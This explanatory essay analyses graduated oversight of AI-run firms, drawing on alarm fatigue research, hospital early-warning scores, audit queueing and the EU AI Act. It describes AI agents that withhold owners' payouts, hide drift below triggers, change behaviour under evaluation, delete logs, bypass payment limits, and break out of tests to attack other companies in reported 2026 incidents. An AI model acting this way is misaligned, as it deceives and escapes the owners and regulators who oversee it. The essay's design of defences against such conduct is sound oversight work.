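In the thousand-firm example, more than nine in ten flags fall on sound firms. The calculations assumed that the overseer's staff would handle the hundredth flag as carefully as the first. But people tend to respond less often and more slowly to an alarm that is usually wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The effect is strongest on the lowest rung of a ladder, where most of the firms will be sound. An official who has sent fifty letters and read fifty harmless explanations may only skim the next reply. If that reply came from a drifted firm, the case may never reach an audit or a pause, so a lower rung that is easy to use can make the higher rungs less effective.

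### Why people stop answering

Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss few dangers, and accept many false alarms as a result, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, cite experiments in which people responded slowly, or not at all, when fewer than half of an alarm's signals were true. Auditing a flagged firm is worthwhile at a 2.5% probability of drift, so far fewer than half of the alarms in a well-designed ladder will be true.

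After frequent false alarms, some people may stop responding because they judge that it is not worth the effort. If so, making it easier to respond could help even if the alarms don't improve. The usual explanation is that false alarms destroy trust, but Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that recent research has failed to confirm this.

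The effect does not appear in every study. In the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. The paper also cites a simulator study in which false alarms had some benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. An overseer who distrusts an indicator and keeps reading the bank statements may likewise notice drift that the indicator misses.

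### Alarms that state how likely the danger is

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had participants do a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal. A simulated monitoring system used colour or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. These graded alarms helped participants divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms. The yes-or-no alarm was right 43% of the time, and participants answered about 70% of its signals. The graded system split the same signals into alarms that were right 88% of the time and warnings that were right 29% of the time. Participants answered 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. They ignored more signals in total than with the yes-or-no alarm, but mostly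 the ones that were likely to be false.

In the follow-up by Wiczorek and colleagues, 44 students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while a system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The system gave 68 alerts. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container, based only on the alert.

| Alarm system | Alert | Share of alerts that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
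| Yes-or-no | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two grades of alert | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three grades of alert | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with the yes-or-no alarm, and fewer still with three. They made fewer needless repairs, but did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. With three grades, they ignored nearly all of the 34 yellow alerts, although about six were true. The researchers suspect that some students treated yellow as "all clear", in which case a yes-or-no alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

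The scoring made it sensible to ignore yellow alerts. A needless repair and a missed fault each lost two points, so by the cost-loss rule a repair was worthwhile only if the container was more likely than not to be faulty. The students had no lower-stakes response to a weak warning, which is what a ladder provides. The 2014 experiment came closer to a ladder, because some participants could check an alert against the underlying data before acting. Checking improved their decisions with both kinds of alarm, but slowed their other work only with the yes-or-no alarm. Combining the graded alarm with checking gave the best results.

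This supports giving overseers both a graded indicator and an easy way to investigate further. But faults were far more common in these simulations than drift probably is, and participants in the follow-up were told how often each alert was right. An overseer's staff may wait years for a true flag without knowing how many true flags to expect.

### What false tornado warnings cost

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where this share is higher. Among tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, a rise of one standard deviation in the share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, other things being equal.

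*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of how people responded to warnings, which casualty figures do not show. It covered 804 people in 17 places, each surveyed within a month of a storm or a false alarm. Where the share of a county's warnings that were false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet residents of counties with higher shares did not reliably report more false alarms, and about 65% of all respondents thought false alarms were very rare in their area. Experience of false alarms may therefore change people's behaviour without their noticing. The researchers urge caution, partly because the average response rate was only 11%.

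*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such link among about 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents acted on a warning, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. The measure of false alarms may have been too noisy to reveal an effect. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, which can easily happen by chance where warnings are few.

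Lim and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues, in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. An overseer who raises the alarm threshold to protect the staff's confidence may therefore lose that confidence when a firm drifts without being flagged. Simmons and Sutter doubted that the Weather Service could save lives by trading one kind of error for the other.

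Some evidence suggests that false warnings reduce responses, but the question is not settled. That evidence concerns people who hear a few warnings a year and are not officially told when one was false. An overseer's staff handle flags every week and usually learn the outcome, so the laboratory experiments may be a closer comparison. However, managers can notice when staff stop responding.

### Early-warning scores in hospitals

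English hospitals use graduated responses every day. Nurses measure six vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, and combine them into the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2). The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out what staff should do at each score.

| Score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Continue routine monitoring |
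| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any single sign | Hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
| 5–6 | Hourly | A clinician trained in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

In further guidance, the Royal College of Physicians expects an urgent assessment within 30 minutes and a senior review within 60 if the patient does not improve.

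Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, measured the workload this would create at a Birmingham hospital. They checked whether each patient died or entered intensive care within 24 hours of their first score of the day, which happened after only 0.22% of scores. A score of 5 or more was 8.8 times as common before such an event as otherwise, which makes it slightly more informative than the flag in the thousand-firm example, which was eight times as common among drifted firms. Even so, clinicians using that threshold would have to assess 52 patients to find one who was about to die or enter intensive care, and they would miss 54% of these events. At a threshold of 7, they would assess 25 patients for each event they found and miss 74%.

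Nurses recorded an average of 4.5 scores per patient per day, any of which could set off an alert. If clinicians answered every score of 5 or more and spent an hour on each, 100 occupied beds would need 7.8 full-time clinicians. Answering only each patient's highest score of the day would need 2.6. Overseers can reduce their workload in a similar way by keeping one open case per firm and adding later flags to it. Lowering the threshold to catch another ten percentage points of events would roughly double the number of alerts.

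Combining several signs reduces false alarms but misses more real events. On the surgical wards studied in *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, alarms on single vital signs gave early warning of 13 out of 15 events, but they sounded twice per patient per day and 84% were false. A combined score of 5 or more from the nurses' measurements triggered a twentieth as many alarms, of which 54% were false, but detected 27% of events.

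### Whether the response saves lives

The MERIT trial (2005) randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team, which staff could call when a patient met set criteria, or to carry on as before. Hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others. But their combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.3 per 1,000, compared with 5.9 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

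One likely reason is that staff often did not call the teams. They called for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. Staff could disregard the trigger, just as the bank supervisors could see problems and not act. Results also improved in both groups during the trial, which made any effect of the teams harder to detect.

Later evidence is mixed. A 2015 review by Maharaj and colleagues pooled 29 studies and found fewer deaths and cardiac arrests in hospitals with such teams, but many of the studies compared hospitals before and after the teams were introduced, so other improvements may have contributed. A 2021 Cochrane review by McGaughey and colleagues concluded, with low certainty, that early-warning scores and response teams may make little or no difference to deaths.

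Escobar and colleagues (2020) reported a better result from Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California, where a computer model scored patients automatically. Its alerts went first to specially trained nurses working remotely, who reviewed each case before contacting the hospital's response team. After adjustment for other differences, patients who reached the alert threshold were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals without the system. The study was not randomised and cannot separate the model's benefit from the nurses'. Still, a small group that reads every flag could keep most of the false ones from reaching an overseer's senior auditors.

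### When flags arrive faster than audits

Even staff who never tire can handle only so many flags. Suppose that each quarter brings another 107 flags like those in the thousand-firm example, and the auditors can finish 80 audits. The backlog then grows by 27 firms a quarter. After one year, a newly flagged firm waits about four months for its audit, and after three years the wait is about a year.

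By then the lowest rung mostly just delays action. If a drifted firm does its 400 units of damage evenly over two years, half of it happens during a one-year wait for an audit, and auditing the firm saves almost nothing compared with leaving it alone. The overseer could still truthfully report 80 completed audits a quarter, so that figure would not reveal the problem.

Discarding the surplus flags would be better than letting them queue. With enough auditors for all 107 flags, the audits save 1,451 per quarter compared with inaction. An overseer who audits 80 at random and discards the rest saves about 1,085 per quarter, and this saving lasts because the wait never grows.

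Queues also form when capacity slightly exceeds the average flow, because flags arrive in clusters and some audits take longer than others. In the simplest model, flags arrive at random, audit lengths vary widely, and one team audits one firm at a time. If λ flags arrive per week on average and the team can finish μ audits per week, the average time from flag to result is 1/(μ − λ) weeks. A quarterly total of 107 is about eight a week, which gives these delays:

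| Audits the team can finish per week | Share of time the team is busy | Average time from flag to result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | under 2 days |
| 10 | 80% | 3.5 days |
| 9 | 89% | 1 week |
| 8.5 | 94% | 2 weeks |
| 8.1 | 99% | 10 weeks |

A manager who cuts auditors' idle time from 20% to 1% makes firms wait about twenty times as long. Spare capacity matters even more if many firms run on the same AI model. Suppose a faulty update causes 300 extra flags in one week. If a team can finish ten audits a week and eight new flags still arrive each week, it can clear two from the backlog. At that rate, the backlog would last almost three years. The team would do better to audit twenty of the 300, look for a common fault and ask the model's developer to repair it.

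### Choosing which firms to examine

An overseer short of auditors can start with the strongest flags. Suppose that 37 of the 107 flags are strong and include six of the eight drifted firms, and the 70 weak flags include the other two. With 80 audits, the overseer can examine all the strong flags and 43 of the weak ones, which reaches 7.2 drifted firms on average, compared with six if it chooses all 80 at random.

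A firm that learns how the ranking works can try to stay among the weak flags. Ranking may also lead staff to ignore weak flags altogether, as the students ignored yellow alerts. To prevent this, the overseer could have software ask each weakly flagged firm for outside evidence. A person would need to look only at the evidence that arrives, or at the firms that send none.

Random audits of unflagged firms can reveal drift that the indicator misses, but they rarely find it when it is uncommon. In the example, two of the 893 unflagged firms have drifted. Ten random audits a quarter would catch one of them about once in twelve years, and would wrongly fail a sound firm about every six months. But they cost only 20 a quarter, and they become more useful if drift suddenly spreads. If a tenth of the unflagged firms drifted, the same ten audits would find about one a quarter, though the overseer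 might need several quarters to distinguish this from the usual false failures. With random audits, firms also can't rely on a normal reading to avoid being audited.

Another method is to test the staff. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. An overseer could mix a few invented files on drifted firms with the real ones and count how many of the invented ones the staff pass as sound. The invented files take up some staff time, but they also give people who seldom see a drifted firm a reason to keep looking.

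### Learning from false alarms

One official's experience is a poor guide to an indicator's value. If 7.5% of flags are true, an official who handles 30 of them still has a one in ten chance of never finding a drifted firm, and may conclude that the flags are worthless. The overseer should therefore pool its officials' results. If 8 out of 107 flags are true, the underlying rate could be between about 4% and 14%, and a year of similar results would narrow this to between 5% and 10%. Both ranges are above the 2.5% at which an audit becomes worthwhile, so neither would justify a higher threshold.

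The records should also state why each false alarm happened. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not occur, 35% a warning without good reason, and 7% a test or malfunction. If a customer's late payment sets off a flag on the freight company, the indicator is working as intended, but if a change in the accounting software sets it off, the indicator needs repair.

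A firm that corrects itself after a letter should be recorded separately from false alarms. If the overseer counts it as a false alarm, every successful letter will make the indicator look worse, and a threshold revised on that basis will exclude the firms that letters help most. The Birmingham study largely avoided this problem because the hospital recorded NEWS2 scores while its alerts still ran on an older score. The researchers could therefore see what followed a high NEWS2 score that had not itself triggered a response. An overseer could likewise record a new indicator for a few quarters while acting only on the old one, though any drift that only the new indicator detected would go unanswered during that time.

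Thresholds can also vary between cases. In its guidance, the Royal College asks clinicians to record an individual trigger score for a patient's next response. If the owners of the freight company confirm that one large customer always pays late, they could allow for that delay when they judge the next payout. The allowance should expire when the customer's contract does, or the agents could use it to hide a later shortfall.

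### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer could read every flag as it arrives and dismiss the ones with a good explanation. Suppose it dismisses 80% of the flags on sound firms and 10% of those on drifted ones. Only 27 of the 107 flags would then reach the auditors, so the queue would disappear. The total cost would fall from 2,549 to about 2,209, not counting the cost of running the reviewer.

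The reviewer may accept the same bad reasoning as the agents it reviews, much as an audit can repeat an indicator's errors. If it finds a drifted firm's explanations convincing half the time, it dismisses four of the eight drifted firms and the total cost rises to about 3,067, compared with about 2,915 for auditing 80 flags at random. With the other numbers unchanged, the reviewer improves on auditing every flag only if it dismisses fewer than about a quarter of the drifted firms.

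Using a different model as the reviewer helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers. The overlap may differ when models review a firm's conduct rather than answer test questions.

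An overseer can estimate how often the AI reviewer misses real drift by having human auditors check a random sample of the flags it dismisses, using evidence from outside the firm. With 20 such audits a quarter, the overseer would expect to find three or four drifted firms a year if the reviewer dismisses half of the drifted firms, and fewer than one if it dismisses a tenth. The auditors would have time for this because the reviewer would leave them fewer than 30 other cases.

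## Graded powers over AI, and drift too fast or too well hidden for them

Some graduated responses already exist for AI. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission graded powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers have proposed scales for ranking warning signs and incidents. These schemes cover AI models, their developers and individual incidents, but not AI-run organisations. An overseer of the freight company could therefore copy parts of their design but not use the powers they grant.

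### The European Union's powers over AI models

The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it, according to the European Commission, and can send it a formal warning called a qualified alert. A simple majority of the panel must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can then use the powers below, though it can also use them without an alert.

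| Step | What it allows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Talks with the provider before a request or measure | None, and the step is optional |
| Information request (Article 91) | Questions and demands for documents, with a deadline | The Commission needs the answers to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Tests of the model, with access that can include source code | The answers are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
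| Measures (Article 93) | Compliance steps, mitigation of risks, then restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach |

Fines accompany the other steps, so even ignoring a request for information is risky. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires every request to warn the provider of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and holds the provider responsible even if its lawyers reply for it. The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines for refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure.

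If the answers fall short, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to test the model. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during a structured dialogue to reduce the risk, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

These articles leave nearly every step to the Commission's judgement. They describe what it "may" do, but set no threshold at which it must act and no deadline for deciding. Prompt corrective action sets both for bank supervisors, so it does much more than the Act to prevent forbearance.

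The order of the steps is also less strict than it appears. The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a restriction or recall, although these are harsher. Read literally, it would let the Commission go straight from a question to a recall, though a court might expect more evidence.

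### Questions, and so far only questions

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the requests.

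One set of requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

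The Commission has also publicly mentioned its harshest power. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its next known step was milder. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests and entered other companies' systems, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

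As of early December, those questions were the latest known step. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that information requests always come first and investigations can follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines.

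The Act's coverage of these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the testing of models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the incidents as a test case for whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test. Graduated responses for AI-run organisations should specify in advance whether they apply during trial periods, because a firm's agents may do their first serious damage then.

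The Commission also depends heavily on what companies report. Providers must tell it about incidents immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Virkkunen says that they have sent reports, but that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. She also says that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In those cases, a regulator that starts by asking the company questions will learn little.

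### Scales for warnings and incidents

An overseer can use the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels to describe how serious the evidence is. At level 1, signs of lost control appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several incidents in deployed systems. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

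Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the framework, explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that people can still intervene and reverse the problem at level 3, but that this ability may start to break down at level 4. The same distinction is useful for the freight company. An unpaid dividend can still be paid while the cash remains in the account, but may not be once the agents spend it.

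The levels work less well as triggers for a single organisation, because several of them depend on how many incidents people have seen across all deployments. If ten times as many firms use AI agents, there will be about ten times as many incidents, which can raise the level even if each firm is as safe as before. Incidents that are successfully hidden leave the level too low.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) classify incidents by the international response they need. An assessor works through eight criteria in order, starting with whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Later criteria cover the severity of the harm, its spread across borders and whether it is irreversible. The researchers tried the scheme on ten real incidents and escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

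| Class | Response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Coordination between countries | State-backed hackers using an AI coding tool for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes |
| Alert | Shared information or help | A coding agent publicly targeting a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | No international response | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |

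The coding agent's conduct is the closest of these to drift, and the scheme produced only an alert for it. The scheme would probably discard the freight company's withheld payouts, which would be correct for its purpose but wouldn't help the owners.

Two parts of the scheme would transfer well. The assessor can group incidents that share a cause and judge them together, as European rules require banks to do with computer failures. Ten late payouts at ten firms might each look trivial, but if the firms all use the same model, one fault may have caused them all. The scheme also immediately escalates three kinds of incident, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft or leakage of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and loss of control by the developer. The World Health Organization likewise requires countries to report even a single case of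 smallpox.

The test was small, and other assessors might have reached different results. Much depends on judgement, as in the deepfake case. Gomez and colleagues escalated it for its combined severity, although under the numerical definitions it reached only level 3 of 5 in any one category of harm.

Gomez and colleagues argue that the EU's reporting rules and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, are built around separate events, so they can miss harm that continues at a low level without a clear beginning. Drift often follows this pattern. They propose setting a normal rate for each kind of harm and responding when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. They concede that nobody yet has enough data to set those rates, and that developers will otherwise choose their own.

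### Recalling a model that many firms share

The EU could recall the model that the freight company's agents run on, but this would also affect every sound firm using it. Suppose 400 of the thousand firms share one model and switching to another costs each of them 10, as much as a pause, so the recall costs 4,000 in total. If 1% of the 400 have drifted and the recall cures them, it prevents a loss of only 1,600. The recall would be worthwhile only if more than 2.5% of them had drifted.

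A faulty update could easily push the share above that level. A recall would then be quicker than 400 audits and would also reach drifted firms that no indicator had flagged. The Commission's powers are therefore better suited to faults shared by many organisations than to a single firm that has departed from its owners' instructions.

### When the damage comes first

The thousand-firm example assumed that dissolving a drifted firm prevents the whole loss of 400, however long the overseer takes. Let d be the share of that loss that occurs before dissolution. Auditing flagged firms and dissolving those that fail stops 7.2 drifted firms on average, so delay adds 7.2 × 400 × d, or 2,880d, to the original cost of 2,549. Leaving every firm alone costs 4,000, so this ladder is cheaper only while

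2,549 + 2,880d < 4,000,

which means while d is below about one half.

Suppose dissolution comes 24 weeks after drift begins: six weeks until the next quarterly reading, twelve for the audit, and six for the owners to respond and the overseer to decide. If damage accumulates at a steady rate, that rate determines how much is done before dissolution.

| Time over which the damage occurs | Share of loss before dissolution | Total cost of the ladder |
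|---|---|---|
| Two years | 23% | 3,214 |
| One year | 46% | 3,878 |
| Six months | 92% | 5,207 |
| A few days | 100% | 5,429 |

The ladder stops being worthwhile when the damage takes less than about 48 weeks. Prompt corrective action had the same weakness with banks that failed soon after their capital fell below the threshold. But even in the last row, losses under the ladder are less than half of the 11,500 lost by dissolving every flagged firm immediately, so fast drift doesn't justify dissolving firms on an ordinary flag.

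A better remedy is to stop the damage while the audit continues. A partial restriction that costs each of the 107 flagged firms 2 would cost 214 in total, and is worthwhile if more than about 7% of the loss would otherwise occur during the audit. A full pause at 10 per firm would cost 1,070, and is worthwhile only if that share exceeds 37%. Both thresholds assume that the drifted firm cannot get around the restriction or pause.

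### Dates from the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Other incidents took longer to emerge. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI's agents probed US government websites during the summer, and the company had disclosed this by 25 September, according to the Associated Press.

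No exchange of letters could have limited the damage from the three-day Hugging Face attack. An overseer who sent a letter on the first day and allowed ten working days for a reply, as SEC staff usually do, might have waited until 24 July for the answer, eleven days after the attack ended. The Commission's questions of 6 November came 118 days after the attack began, though that comparison is a little unfair because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August and the developers had responded long before November.

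Drift in an organisation's ordinary business will often be slower. The freight company pays its owners quarterly, so its agents could not withhold a year's profit in three days. But they could sign a ten-year lease or send the entire reserve to another account in an afternoon. So one firm can pose both slow and fast risks, and the ladder may be adequate only for the slow ones.

Some governments want to shorten the delay by preparing before an incident. Finland and Estonia have asked for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary has proposed national contact points for when a provider loses control of its model, and a team of independent evaluators given security clearance in advance. An overseer of AI-run firms could likewise save weeks by choosing auditors and agreeing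 on access to records before any indicator changes.

### Staying below the trigger

An organisation that knows the triggers can also drift without setting them off. Suppose half of the ten drifted firms learn to look normal, so the indicator flags them only as often as it flags sound firms. It then produces 4.5 true flags on average instead of 8, and the chance that a flagged firm has drifted falls from 7.5% to 4.3%. Auditing the flagged firms is still worthwhile, but the total cost rises to about 3,490. If more than about three-quarters of the drifted firms hide this way, the audits cost more than they save.

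A trigger that firms evade can still limit the harm. If the freight company's agents pay out 61% to avoid a trigger at 60%, they can withhold at most 39%. The owners may tolerate that for a while. The greater danger is that the agents will drift in a way the trigger does not measure, for example by paying inflated prices to a supplier they also control.

An AI-run organisation that is hiding drift can learn from an audit what the auditor examines, and move the drift elsewhere. Closer testing may not solve this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology reports evidence that AI systems can change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. This applies to the EU's model evaluations and to an inspection of one firm.

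Random audits would still find few drifted firms. If five firms were hiding their drift, ten audits a quarter among the unflagged firms would catch one about every four and a half years, instead of every twelve years. A firm that failed a random audit would have only a 10% chance of having drifted. That is too low to justify dissolving it, so a failed audit should lead to a second one using different evidence.

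Choosing the measures at random may work better. The overseer could publish a list of ten, including debts, leases, supplier prices and changes to the agents' permissions, and each quarter secretly draw three to examine. If a firm has drifted on only one measure, the overseer has a 76% chance of examining that measure within a year. To be sure of escaping notice, the agents would have to keep all ten normal, which would leave them little room to drift.

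Copying a firm's records just before questioning it could alert the agents. The firm's systems should therefore send copies to an outsider every hour, whether or not anyone suspects anything. But the agents may learn to leave revealing messages out of the firm's records, so the auditor will still need the bank's records.

### Secret thresholds and fair treatment

An overseer could also keep its thresholds secret, but a firm cannot comply with a rule it does not know, or show that the overseer has applied it wrongly. Secrecy would let an overseer invent a threshold afterwards to punish a firm it disliked. It would also make differences between individual officials, like those among SEC staff, harder to notice.

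Under the AI Act, the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), adds procedural rights from an earlier EU regulation. These protections take time and reveal what the Commission suspects, but a regulator that could close firms without them would be dangerous in other ways.

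The overseer can reduce the conflict by keeping secret only what it needs to. The firm should know what conduct its owners or the law require, and which findings could lead to a pause or dissolution. It does not need to know the exact reading that triggers a closer audit, because an audit does not decide whether the firm has done anything wrong. An outside body, such as a court, could hold these thresholds in a sealed file from the start of the year. If the firm complained of unfair treatment, that body could check whether the overseer had followed them.

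Fairness matters less when the overseer owns the firm. The three owners of the freight company may inspect its books without explaining themselves to its agents. A regulator investigating the company has to treat the owners fairly, since they would bear the loss if the regulator made a mistake.

### Signs that skip rungs

Some signs should lead to an immediate pause, without a letter or an audit first. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the risk and its results. Gomez and Machado's shorter account, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warns that a rule requiring confirmed harm may take effect only after the chance to intervene has passed.

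For the freight company, such signs might include an agent deleting its logs, copying the firm's passwords to an unknown server, or bypassing a payment limit. The owners should list the signs in advance and choose ones that rarely appear in firms that haven't drifted. An agent rewriting its own rules would be a poor choice, since Skyfall AI's agent did so to fix an ordinary fault.

These rules produce more severe false alarms. Suppose a sign appears in three of the ten drifted firms and in 1% of the 990 sound ones. About 13 firms show it, and the chance that any one of them has drifted is 23%. That is just below the 25% needed for dissolution but may be enough for an immediate pause. Pausing all 13 costs 129, which is worthwhile if acting early prevents at least 43 of the 400 that each drifted firm would lose. But about ten of the paused firms are sound. The full ladder, with an audit before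 each pause, would pause only about five sound firms, so adding these ten could triple the number.

If only one sound firm in a thousand showed the sign, a firm showing it would have a 75% chance of having drifted, high enough to justify dissolution. Even then, the average loss from pausing the firm and inquiring first would be about 99, against 100 from dissolving it at once. Pausing such firms rather than dissolving them therefore loses almost nothing and leaves room to correct a mistake about how rare the sign is.

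If a faulty software update made 300 sound firms appear to have deleted their logs, such a rule would pause them all at a cost of 3,000, more than the entire ladder costs in the example. An attacker could also plant a false sign to shut down a competitor. The overseer should therefore have someone on duty to examine each automatic pause within hours, and a simple way to lift many pauses at once if they share a cause. Each paused firm should also get a hearing within days, since it had none before the pause.

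### Limits that apply before any sign

A trigger comes too late if the first sign of drift is an act that nobody can undo. Such acts could instead be limited from the start. For example, the freight company's bank could hold large payments to new recipients for 48 hours. The delay on large contracts, suggested earlier to prevent a rush before a pause, would serve the same purpose.

These limits apply to every firm, so each must cost little per firm. If 1% of firms have drifted, a limit that prevents half of the 400 loss at each drifted firm is worth having only if it costs less than 2 per firm. A limit can also make the rest of the ladder useful. Suppose that 60% of the loss normally occurs before dissolution and that a limit reduces this to 30%. Auditing flagged firms then costs 3,413 in total instead of 4,277, compared with 4,000 for inaction. The saving of 587 over inaction would cover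 a limit costing up to about 0.6 for each of the thousand firms.

How strict a limit should be depends on how quickly the overseer can act. If at most 2% of what is at stake can leave the firm each week, up to just under half can leave during a response that takes 24 weeks. If the overseer can impose an effective pause within two weeks, the limit can be more than ten times as loose with the same maximum loss. The owners should exempt ordinary bills that match completed deliveries, because a strict limit would otherwise stop the firm from paying its carriers.

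Sound firms will still lose some opportunities. The freight company might miss a cheap second-hand lorry because the bank held the deposit for two days. The owners can reduce such losses by keeping one person available to approve urgent payments, but that person has to check each request with someone outside the firm. Otherwise the agents could bypass the limit by describing every payment as urgent.
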